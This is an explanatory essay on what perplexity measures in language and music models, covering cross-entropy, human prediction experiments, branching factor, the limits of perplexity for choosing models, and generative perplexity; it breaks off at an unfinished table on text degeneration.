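Suppose a melody has four equally likely next notes, and a model gives each of them a probability of 1/8. The other half goes to notes the composer would never write. The surprisal is 3 bits whichever note comes next, so the perplexity is 8 even though only four notes can come next.

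The general rule follows from the definition of cross-entropy. With p for the true distribution and q for the model's:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p / q)

The terms on the right are the entropy of the data and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product:

perplexity = exp(entropy of the data) × exp(divergence of the model from the data)

In the example, the perplexity is 4 × 2 = 8. The first factor is the number of real options, and the second is how many times the model's errors multiply that number. Brown and colleagues measure a model's inaccuracy by the same difference between cross-entropy and entropy, without exponentiating it.

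A perplexity of 20 could mean an average of 19 real options and a nearly perfect model, or 5 real options and a poor model, and we can't tell which without knowing the entropy of the data. But if two models score 20 and 16 on the same tokens, the number of real options is the same for both and cancels when we divide the scores, so the ratio of 1.25 comes entirely from the difference in their errors.

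A model can also be wrong by being too narrow. Suppose a second model gives two of the four real notes a probability of 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each. The entropy of its own distribution is equivalent to a choice among about 2.2 equally likely notes. Half the time, the composer writes one of the notes given 0.01, so the model's held-out perplexity is 14.3, compared with 8 for the first model, which spread its probability over too many notes. A high held-out perplexity therefore doesn't show that a model spreads its probability widely, since the model may be concentrating it on too few notes.

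Comparing a model's average entropy with its average surprisal on real data partly checks whether its confidence is justified. Scheibner and colleagues compared the two for four language models and found that, with long contexts, they agreed closely for three. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, had an entropy consistently below its surprisal, so it was somewhat overconfident. A very good model would show close agreement, but so would a model that always gives every letter its overall frequency in the language, because its errors in different contexts cancel out in the average.

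### How many continuations do people see?

Shannon, who founded information theory, studied how predictable English is by having people guess text. In one experiment, a person guessed a passage letter by letter, with the space as a 27th letter, and saw the right answer after each miss. The person got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69 percent. In another, the person kept guessing until they found the right letter. They needed one guess for 79 of 102 letters and more than five guesses for eight.

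Guess counts don't reveal probabilities directly. Suppose someone finds the right letter on the first guess 80 percent of the time and on the second guess otherwise. Every letter might have been a choice between two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or 60 percent of the letters might have been certain and the other 40 percent coin flips, which would produce the same record with an average entropy of 0.4 bits. Shannon's upper and lower bounds generalise these two cases. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) attributes this limitation to the task, which asks for the best prediction and not for an estimate of its probability.

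For readers who knew the preceding 100 letters, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, equivalent to 1.5 and 2.5 equally likely letters. The range is much wider for whole words, which average 5.5 characters including the space. The bounds become 3.3 and 7.2 bits per word, which put the perplexity anywhere between 10 and 140. The bounds are also noisy because they came from only 100 samples of text. The upper bound rises from 1.7 bits with 13 known letters to 2.1 bits with 14, even though more context can't make the next letter harder to predict.

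Scheibner and colleagues repeated the exercise with language models, which give the probabilities directly. With 100 characters of context, the models' surprisal on web text was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest they tested, with no sign of levelling off. Surprisal on poems was higher than on web text or Wikipedia and did seem to level off. The branching factor of English therefore depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the predictor has already seen.

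#### Betting on Bach

For music, *On the Entropy of Music* (Manzara, Witten and James, 1991) used betting instead of guessing. In a tournament for novice, intermediate and expert musicians, a computer program showed a Bach chorale melody up to a certain note, and the players bet on the next pitch.

Betting can reveal the probability a player assigns to each pitch, which guessing can't. In a simplified version of the game, there are 20 possible pitches, a winning bet pays 20 times the stake, and the player spreads all their capital over the pitches. If they put a quarter of it on the right pitch, their capital grows fivefold, and dividing 5 by 20 recovers the probability of 1/4, or 2 bits. Capital grows fastest in the long run for players who bet in proportion to the probabilities they believe, so they have a reason to bet honestly.

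Witten, Manzara and Conklin (1992), in *Comparing Human and Computational Models of Music Prediction*, then compared the players with a program that had learned from 95 other chorales:

| Melody | People, bits per note | Program, bits per note | People, perplexity | Program, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorale 151 | 1.97 | 2.09 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Chorale 61 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

In effect, people were choosing among three or four notes, and the program among slightly more. The comparison favours the people a little. Their score combines the bets of several players, and a combined estimate often beats the best individual. They could also see the rhythm of the whole melody, so they knew when a phrase was about to end, while the program had only the preceding notes.

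The number of options varied within both melodies, though, rather than staying at three or four. Surprisal mostly dropped at the ends of phrases and rose in the middle or just after a new phrase began. The players' largest peak in Chorale 151 came at an upward leap of a minor seventh, which is very rare in this style, and the program also predicted that note poorly. The same notes were generally hard to predict for both the players and the program, which Witten and colleagues take as a sign that the method measures something about the music itself.

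The program was also overconfident at times. In Chorale 61, it assigned a probability of 99.7 percent to a falling step to F, but the next note was another G. That note contributed at least 8.4 bits to the total, or about 0.15 bits to the program's average over the melody's 57 notes. The whole gap between the program and the players was 0.24 bits. With only two melodies and so much depending on single notes, I would take "three or four" as a rough figure for chorale tunes only. A pop song or a jazz solo could be very different.

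#### Models now predict text better than people do

Witten and colleagues expected machines to overtake people in a narrow genre like the chorales. Language models had overtaken people on ordinary web text by 2022. Shlegeris and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the next token and showed them the right answer after each of their 18,530 guesses. People were right 29 percent of the time on average, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. Even the smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, but they did no better than the rest. Part of the gap between people and models may come from the unfamiliar way tokenizers cut up text, since the gap shrank considerably when only whole words counted.

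A second experiment tried to estimate human perplexity. People can't assign a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so the players saw two candidates, one of which was the real next token, and said how likely each was. If a player thinks the alternatives are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 times as likely as the right token, the player's probability for the right token is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. To avoid asking about every alternative, the experiment sampled them from a small language model, GPT-2, and corrected for the sampling.

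By this estimate too, people did worse than small language models. But some players found the scoring confusing, they could choose from only 11 probability levels, and one badly calibrated answer can add a lot of surprisal. The human score therefore depends on both how well people know English and how well they express probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is probably high but that they have no good way to measure it precisely.

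They also trace the widely repeated claim that human perplexity is about 12 to an earlier study in which people rated how human sentences seemed, but didn't predict any words. The study fitted a curve relating these ratings to the perplexities of some weak models, then extended it far beyond those models to estimate human perplexity.

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give two reasons why models predict the next word better than people do. Models have seen far more text, up to 15 trillion words compared with at most 100 million for a child of 12, and they remember much more of it. For a reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born, many cities could finish a sentence about his birthplace, but for a model that has memorised the answer, only one is likely. Models can also retrieve the exact wording of an earlier passage that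 readers have forgotten. Up to a point, models that predicted text better were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Since about 2022, further gains in text prediction have made the reading-time predictions worse.

A model's branching factor can differ from the number of continuations a person would think of. This is probably true for music too. *Cortical activity during naturalistic music listening reflects short-range predictions* compared listeners' brain responses with several computer models of melody. The responses fitted predictions based on long experience of music but only a short stretch of the current piece. A music model with several minutes of context could assign a probability close to 1 to the return of an opening theme that many listeners would not expect.

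### How many options does a model keep open?

All these measurements use existing music or text. The output branching factor measures the effective number of options during generation, so the model has to generate its own output first. Calculating the exact value would require the entropy over all possible outputs, and there are too many to list.

Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor by drawing 50 outputs for each prompt. At each step of an output, using the surprisal of the token the model drew takes less memory than computing the entropy of the next-token distribution. The entropy requires storing and summing over the whole vocabulary at every step, which takes a lot of memory for long outputs.

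This works because a model's surprisal at its own random choices equals its entropy on average. In the earlier example of four notes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy was 1.75 bits. A single draw gives a surprisal of 1, 2 or 3 bits. The model draws the 1-bit note half the time, the 2-bit note a quarter of the time and a 3-bit note the remaining quarter, which averages 1.75 bits. In a long output, surprisals above and below the entropy of their steps largely cancel. Yang and colleagues rely on a theorem that the difference per token between surprisal and entropy shrinks towards zero as the output gets longer, even if the statistics of the sequence change.

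Short outputs have too few draws for the random variation to average out, so they compute the entropy exactly for these and recommend switching methods between 20 and 50 tokens. The shortcut also requires drawing tokens from the same probabilities used in the calculation. If a program always picked the most likely of the four notes, the surprisal would be 1 bit every time and the estimate would be too low.

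Even with this method, the results are lower bounds, because a limited sample misses some of the rarer and more varied outputs. The estimated branching factor kept rising as Yang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. They also kept only the most likely tokens at each step, up to 90 percent of the total probability, so the factor describes the model with that setting.

#### What tuning and context do to it

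Preference tuning causes only part of the two- to fivefold drop in branching factor between base and tuned models. In one open series of models, the branching factor for story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example answers, and then to 2.17 after preference tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter version of another model, OLMo-2, training on example answers lowered the factor by 42 percent and preference tuning lowered it by 21 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference tuning had the larger effect, a drop of 26 percent compared with 15 percent.

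The base model already seems to have continuations with a low branching factor. Yang and colleagues let a base model write but had a smaller tuned model supply a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came near the start, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. Tuning may mainly teach a model to open its answers in a certain style, and the rest may follow from the opening.

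The size of the gap between base and tuned models depends a lot on the task and the settings. On science and maths exam questions, with a lower sampling temperature that favours likely tokens, the base version of Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and the tuned version 1.28. Exam answers leave little room for choice, and the lower temperature reduces it further.

The branching factor also usually falls as an output gets longer, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, so the fall doesn't depend on a story or an argument settling on a direction. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. So a model's own output seems to narrow its options, and something unexpected in the context can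 widen them for a while.

Comparing a 30-second clip with a three-minute song by one average is therefore risky, because the longer piece includes more of the late steps, which have fewer likely continuations. Comparing the same positions avoids this problem. The models being compared should also share a tokenizer. All of these experiments used text, so the drop in a music generator could be larger or smaller.

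#### Tokens are not ideas

A story generator can have a higher branching factor than another and still produce fewer distinct stories. Suppose one generator always produces the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of 100 steps. It can produce 2^100 different texts, and its branching factor is 2. A second generator selects one of 16 equally likely plots with its first token, which fixes the other 99 tokens. Its branching factor is the 100th root of 16, or about 1.03.

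Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't detect when two different token sequences mean the same thing. They mention semantic entropy as one remedy. It groups sampled outputs by meaning and measures the spread over the groups. In the example, semantic entropy would be 0 bits for the first generator and 4 bits for the second.

I expect the problem to be worse with codec tokens. Two renderings of the same melody can differ in thousands of tokens because of breath noise, reverberation or the exact attack of a note. A music generator could have a high branching factor from such details and still produce the same tune each time. One could test this by generating many clips from the same prompt, transcribing their melodies and chords, and counting how many distinct ones there are.

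## Choosing between models by their perplexity on human-made data

Most people who compute held-out perplexity use it to choose among several checkpoints, settings or designs, keeping the one with the lowest score. This is safest when the candidates were trained on the same data, use the same tokens and are the same kind of model, such as two next-token transformers. If only the tokenizers differ, converting the scores to a common unit can help. But even a perfectly fair comparison only shows which model predicts better. That model may not be better at its intended task, and researchers have tested this link mostly on speech and text.

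### Word error rates in speech recognition

A speech recogniser uses a language model to decide between words that sound alike. Its users care about the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, built more than thirty language models to see whether perplexity predicts this rate. It did so very well for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, as long as their training text came from the same domain as the speech. The error rate tracked the logarithm of perplexity, so it fell by about as much when perplexity went from 200 to 100 as when it went from 100 to 50.

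The relationship was much weaker when the comparison included other types of models. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld tried several replacements for perplexity, including one that simulated a recogniser by generating lists of competing words. These did better on the mixed set of models, but none was accurate enough to replace running the recogniser.

This is partly because a language model can lower its perplexity by better predicting words that the speech recogniser would have identified correctly anyway.

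### Benchmark scores

For today's language models, benchmark scores have replaced word error rates. Developers usually compare these scores with the model's loss on held-out text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this relationship in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints of models that differed in training data, tokenizer, size, context length, optimizer settings and architecture. The architectures included transformers and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. For each checkpoint, they plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using bits per byte where tokenizers differed.

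Checkpoints trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their architecture or size. Different training data produced a different curve, and even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly. Two models trained on the same data with the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the benchmarks.

But this test used loss on both axes, and a model can give the right answer more probability without ever ranking it first. On one science benchmark, Mamba followed the curve without ever beating random guessing. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) checked accuracy directly for two transformer designs that place their normalization layers differently, and on several easy tasks the two again followed a common trend. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found a single curve for both answer loss and accuracy,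 across model sizes and several ways of stretching limited training data.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) chose its training recipes by held-out loss alone and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project, when benchmark errors showed similar trends to the loss. Small differences in loss are a less reliable guide to benchmark performance. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with altered copies of the text beat the baseline's mean accuracy of 41.0 percent, but their order by loss did not fully match their order by accuracy. Benchmark noise accounts for some of that mismatch. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on a single task varies considerably between checkpoints of one training run, especially for small models.

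#### Different training data

Comparing models trained on different data by perplexity requires a shared test set, and the choice of test set can determine which model ranks higher. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When perplexity was measured on held-out web pages, both groups of models had the same relationship between perplexity and accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. When it was measured on held-out computer code, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag than their perplexity suggested. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the same switch from web pages to code reversed which training collection seemed better.

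RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains little, which probably explains the result. Training on code lowers a model's perplexity on code but doesn't teach it much about everyday scenes. Similarly, if two music models are trained on different catalogues, the one trained on more Baroque music will probably have a lower perplexity on chorales, even if the other writes better pop songs.

The same reanalysis found a smooth, predictable relationship between perplexity and score on only 18 of 46 tasks. On the rest, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse, went up and down, or jumped suddenly. So even a reliable drop in perplexity may not improve the score on a particular task.

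#### Exceptions with the same training data

Architecture sometimes matters, though. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a transformer of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The shallower model had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the benchmarks. This result can be right without contradicting Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because most of their comparisons involved more ordinary designs than a 256-layer model. It is still a good reason to run a few benchmarks before settling on a new architecture.

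Another exception concerns models that will get further training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. They measured each base model's held-out loss, then fine-tuned it on six reasoning datasets and measured how well it solved new problems. The best weight decay among the values they tried was often different for the two purposes:

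| Base model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for held-out loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, someone choosing by perplexity would have picked a base model that did worse after fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model that differed in training objective, data and other settings. Perplexity was also a misleading guide to which of two versions would do better after fine-tuning, and the paper's alternative measures cut the error rate by more than half. Many music generators go through preference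 tuning, so the base model that predicts recordings best may not be the one that responds best to tuning.

### When only a few tokens matter

Perplexity averages over all tokens, but a task can depend on a small share of them. For example, *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) ranked several methods of compressing language models by the resulting perplexity on Wikipedia text. The ranking matched the loss of performance on financial classification tasks, but not on questions that required numerical answers. Models compressed with GPTQ had better perplexity than those compressed with AWQ, but consistently did worse on the numerical questions.

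*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether heavily compressed models could still define rare words. Across nine compressed models, perplexity and the loss of definitions rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But definitions did not start to fail at any particular perplexity. One model's perplexity rose 45 percent, from 7.71 to 11.16, while its definitions held up well. Common words make up most of any test text, so the average used to compute perplexity contains little information about rare ones.

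#### Long contexts

The same problem arises when a model has to use information from much earlier in a sequence. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests that perplexity may mostly measure how well a model handles nearby text. This is plausible, because the last few sentences are usually enough to predict the next word.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* with a test in which the model must find a number in one line of a very long list. Most of the answer repeats wording from the question, so even a model with a short context can predict it. Only the number requires the long context. For the two models they examined, accuracy correlated strongly with perplexity on the number's tokens but hardly at all with perplexity on the other tokens.

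Ordinary text doesn't come with such answers marked. To find the tokens that depend on a long context, Fang and colleagues had a separate reference model predict each token twice, once with the full context and once with only the most recent tokens:

long-short difference = ln p(xₜ | full context) − ln p(xₜ | last K tokens)

In the main experiments, K was 4,096. A token counted as a key token if the difference was greater than 2 and ln p(xₜ | full context) was greater than −2, so the long context had to make the token at least 7.4 times as likely and bring its probability above 13.5 percent. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens had a difference above 2.

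Their measure, LongPPL, is the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL and ordinary perplexity on 50 government reports for a range of language models, then compared both with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores:

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
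|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

A model can have lower perplexity than another even though it is far worse at using long context. Suppose 5 percent of tokens depend on the long context. Model A's surprisal is 2 nats lower than model B's on these tokens and 0.11 nats higher on all the others. Averaged over all tokens, A's advantage is 0.05 × 2 = 0.100 nats per token and B's is 0.95 × 0.11 ≈ 0.105, so B has the lower perplexity.

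Ordinary perplexity may have failed in this test partly because the models came from different developers and had different training data, which weakens the link between loss and benchmark scores. But *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which studies small changes in architecture, also found that neither pretraining loss nor long-context training loss correlated with long-context ability.

LongPPL needs a strong reference model, and it stopped separating good models from bad when Fang and colleagues let each model choose its own key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely high. On short sequences, LongPPL can be worse than ordinary perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used both to rank styles of step-by-step reasoning,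 and ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

In a song, the key tokens might include those where a chorus or theme returns. A music model that retained no information about the theme could still predict most notes well from the previous bar. The nearest evidence from audio concerns speech. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* replaced the average over all tokens with several other measures, which agreed better with people's ratings of the speech.

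### A wrong copy with almost perfect perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues prove an extreme version of the averaging problem in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). In their task, a model reads a string of bits, such as 01010, followed by a stop symbol, and then has to reproduce the string.

The theorem covers transformers that predict one token at a time and use a common type of position encoding. It assumes that the model always outputs the more probable bit and that no probability falls below some tiny fixed value. It also assumes that there is an endless string, such as all zeros, of which the model can copy a beginning of any length, with the probability of each correct bit above 1/2 by a fixed margin. The proof then goes as follows:

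1. Take a long beginning of that string, N bits in all, and flip one bit.
2. The original and the altered string now differ in one position out of N. By an earlier theorem of Pasten and colleagues, such a transformer gives nearly the same probabilities for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions.
3. The original bits had probabilities safely above 1/2, so they remain above 1/2 when the model reads the altered string. The model therefore outputs the original string, which is now wrong in one place.
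4. Only the flipped bit has a large surprisal, and the tiny fixed value limits how large it can be. Its share of the average shrinks towards zero as N grows.

Suppose the model gives one bit the lowest possible probability, one in a million (a surprisal of 13.8 nats), and is certain of every other bit. The altered string then has a perplexity of 1.15 if it is 100 bits long and 1.014 if it is 1,000 bits long, although the model copies it wrongly in both cases.

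Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained for the task and on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. They compared a string of zeros with one ending in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the models' predictions for the two became more alike, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, and the two perplexities got closer. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model miscounted and sometimes predicted that the string would end early, but they followed the same trend.

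The theorem shows that such a string exists, but not how often one would turn up in a test set. It also concerns one model's score on one string, while model selection compares two models on many sequences. And the share of correctly copied bits approaches 100 percent as perplexity approaches 1, so per-token accuracy would not reveal the error either. The problem comes from averaging in a task where a single mistake spoils the result, as it does in a password or a phone number. In music, the effect of a mistake depends on the token. One wrong code among the 6,000 in a 30-second MusicGen clip may be inaudible, but a listener would hear a wrong final chord.

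### Accuracy and confidence

The second half of the paper has nothing to do with averaging over long sequences. It concerns a model that chooses between two options and is always equally confident in its choice. If a is its accuracy and c its confidence, then:

ln(perplexity) = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model with confidence c gives the true option a probability of c when it is right and 1 − c when it is wrong. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.90 has a perplexity of 1.38, while one with an accuracy of 0.92 and a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 1.46. The second model is right more often, but anyone choosing by perplexity would pick the first.

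Veličković and colleagues draw curves showing how accurate a more confident model must be to match the perplexity of the original. For the first model above, the formula gives these values:

| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy it needs for a perplexity of 1.38 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 | 90.7% |
| 0.99 | 93.1% |
| 0.999 | 95.3% |

As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100 percent, because a single mistake made with complete certainty has infinite surprisal.

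A less accurate model can also have the lower perplexity. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 but a confidence of only 0.60 has a perplexity of 1.74. One with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.90 has a perplexity of 1.72, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

#### Is the overconfident model really better?

A defender of perplexity can reply that the model with 0.99 confidence is badly calibrated. That confidence implies one error in 100 cases, but the model makes eight. Its probabilities would mislead anyone who relied on them, for example to decide when to ask for a second opinion, so a measure of prediction quality should penalize the model for this.

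The reply is right about what perplexity measures. For a given accuracy, perplexity is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. If the second model's confidence dropped from 0.99 to 0.92, its perplexity would fall from 1.46 to 1.32, which is lower than the first model's. Developers can often make this correction after training by raising the temperature, here to about 1.9, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order. Fitting a temperature for each model on separate data before comparing them removes much of the problem, at least when a model's confidence is wrong by a similar amount everywhere.

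But if a program always takes the most likely option, only accuracy matters, and the second model is better as it stands. Even if the program samples from the probabilities, the second model gives the right answer 91 percent of the time and the first only 82 percent.

The case for choosing models by perplexity is stronger for music, because there is rarely one right next note. An overconfident generator repeats the continuations it rates most likely more often than human composers would. Overconfidence also raises its perplexity on human music, which makes the measure useful to anyone who wants variety, though listeners who hear only one clip may not mind the repetition.

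#### How often does this happen?

To see whether real training produces such cases, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to classify whether each contained an odd or even number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, checkpoints with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint was among the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities.

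This is one small artificial task that transformers are known to handle badly on longer strings, but the pattern agrees with the results on training data and benchmarks. Perplexity is a good guide when the test resembles both the training data and the intended use. It is a poor one when the model has to go beyond what it has seen, as when a music model trained on 30-second clips is used to write three-minute songs.

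### Good perplexity with bad samples

Everything so far concerns how a model handles existing sequences or questions with known answers, but people judge a music generator by its samples. Veličković and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which Theis and colleagues showed that a model can have a good likelihood and poor samples, or the reverse.

Take a generator that produces noise 99 percent of the time and otherwise uses an excellent music model. The probability of any clip x is:

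p(x) = 0.01 × p_good(x) + 0.99 × p_noise(x)

This probability is at least one hundredth of what the good model gives. The surprisal of a human clip is therefore at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats higher than under the good model alone. Over 1,500 tokens this is 0.003 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 0.3 percent. Someone who plays ten samples has a 90 percent chance of hearing only noise, yet the generator would probably still have lower perplexity than most competing models that don't mix in noise.

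The loss is so small because the noise affects only the first few predictions. Suppose there are 2,048 possible tokens, noise makes them all equally likely, and the good model gives each correct token a probability of 1/20. On the first token of a human clip, the generator then loses 3.9 nats relative to the good model. That token is much more likely under the good model than under noise, so it raises the probability that the clip is music from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2. The generator loses another 0.7 nats on the second token and then predicts almost exactly as well as the good model. During scoring, the human clip's tokens keep the generator predicting music, but when it generates its own clip, it usually starts with noise.

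The reverse case is a generator that has stored its training songs and plays one at random. Its samples sound human because they are copies of human music. It gives any new song a probability of zero, so its held-out perplexity is infinite. If it draws a random string of tokens 1 percent of the time, the perplexity falls to about 2,050, which is still slightly worse than uniform guessing. Here perplexity reveals a real fault that listeners would miss unless they knew the songs.

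#### Do trained models behave like this?

Ordinary training would probably remove the 99 percent noise, because an error of nearly 4 nats is large at the first token and a network can easily learn which tokens tend to open a piece. The noise would also be obvious in a plot of the average surprisal at each position.

The example is also less absurd if someone can select from the output. With 460 samples, the chance of getting at least one good clip is 99 percent. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that when a model makes N attempts and a checker keeps the best, success depends on coverage, meaning how rarely the model gives a human answer less than 1/N of its true probability. If the good model in the mixture matches human music perfectly, the mixture gives every clip at least 1/100 of its true probability, so its coverage is perfect for any N above 100. In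 their experiments on a graph puzzle, coverage predicted success over many attempts better than did the divergence that perplexity measures. The divergence kept improving during training even when coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity was not always the best one to sample from repeatedly.

Image generators show this separation. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues) describes how generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network, produce convincing images but leave out parts of the training data. Models trained on likelihood cover the data more fully but produce poorer images. The gap is likely to be smaller between models of the same kind.

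A more realistic danger for next-token music models is a small error at every step. Suppose a model always gives 0.1 percent of its probability to tokens that don't fit the music. This adds 0.001 nats per token to the average loss and raises perplexity by 0.1 percent, but the chance of generating a 6,000-token clip without any such token is only 0.25 percent. If the model can't recover from a bad token, nearly every clip goes wrong, but if it usually recovers within a few frames, listeners may notice nothing. Held-out perplexity can't distinguish these cases, because the model is scored with only human-made tokens as context, never its own.

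Discarding unlikely tokens during generation reduces the risk and can greatly improve the samples, but it leaves the usual held-out perplexity unchanged.

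## Scoring generated samples by their perplexity under another model

Researchers compute generative perplexity by drawing a few hundred samples from a generator and measuring their perplexity under a fixed scoring model, usually GPT-2 Large. In text research, samples are often 1,024 tokens long. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* used 256 samples per generator, and Franca and Tong used 1,024.

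Published scores are averaged in different ways. *RangeSWA* (2026) cuts long texts into blocks of at most 1,024 tokens and pools the losses, as one should for held-out perplexity. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages the perplexities of individual samples, which gives a higher number. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though both use GPT-2 Large.

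### Why diffusion models rely on it

A text diffusion model often starts from a sequence of blanks and fills in many positions at each step. The exact probability of a finished text is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes by which the model could have reached it, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps.

For diffusion models, developers instead report an upper limit on the loss, which depends on how they calculate it. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one noise setting in this calculation by 1 percent, and the reported perplexity rose from 34.7 to 37.4 with the same model. They also point out that if the upper limit is lower than the exact loss of a next-token model, the diffusion model is the better predictor, but if it is higher, either model could be better. Generative perplexity avoids these problems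 because it needs only samples and a model to score them.

### The best score goes to a generator that repeats itself

Let G be the generator's distribution over whole samples, R the scorer's, and L the number of tokens in a sample. Then:

L × ln(generative perplexity) = −Σ G(x) ln R(x) = −Σ G(x) ln G(x) + Σ G(x) ln( G(x) / R(x) )

The first term on the right is the generator's entropy, and the second is its divergence from the scorer. Held-out perplexity splits the same way, but its entropy term is the entropy of the human test data, which is the same for every model. With generated samples, the entropy term depends on the generator, so a generator can improve its score just by producing less varied output.

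Suppose the generator and the scorer both give the four notes from earlier probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and we then lower the generator's sampling temperature T below 1. This raises each of the generator's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability toward the more likely notes.

| Temperature | Entropy of the generator, bits | Divergence from the scorer, bits | Sum | Generative perplexity |
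|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.750 | 0 | 1.750 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.187 | 0.177 | 1.364 | 2.57 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the three temperatures, 1 gives the worst (highest) perplexity, even though the generator's distribution then matches the scoring model's exactly, and the setting close to 0 gives the best (lowest), even though the generator then produces the same note every time.

The same holds for whole sequences. The logarithm of the score is an average over samples, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. A generator therefore gets the lowest possible score by always outputting the scorer's most probable sequence. Franca and Tong also show that if a generator starts as a perfect copy of the scorer, moving even a little probability to that sequence lowers the score, and moving more lowers it further.

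The divergence term doesn't prevent this, because it averages only over what the generator produces. If a music generator never writes waltzes, its score doesn't reflect the omission. In a held-out test, each waltz would raise the generator's perplexity.

### High probability and repetitive text

Researchers saw the problem in next-token models before they used the score for diffusion models. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2 Large both to continue the openings of web documents and to measure the perplexity of the results. It compared several decoding methods, each of which produced 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search keeps several candidate continuations to look for the most probable one overall. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus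 sampling, which the paper introduced, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95 percent.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
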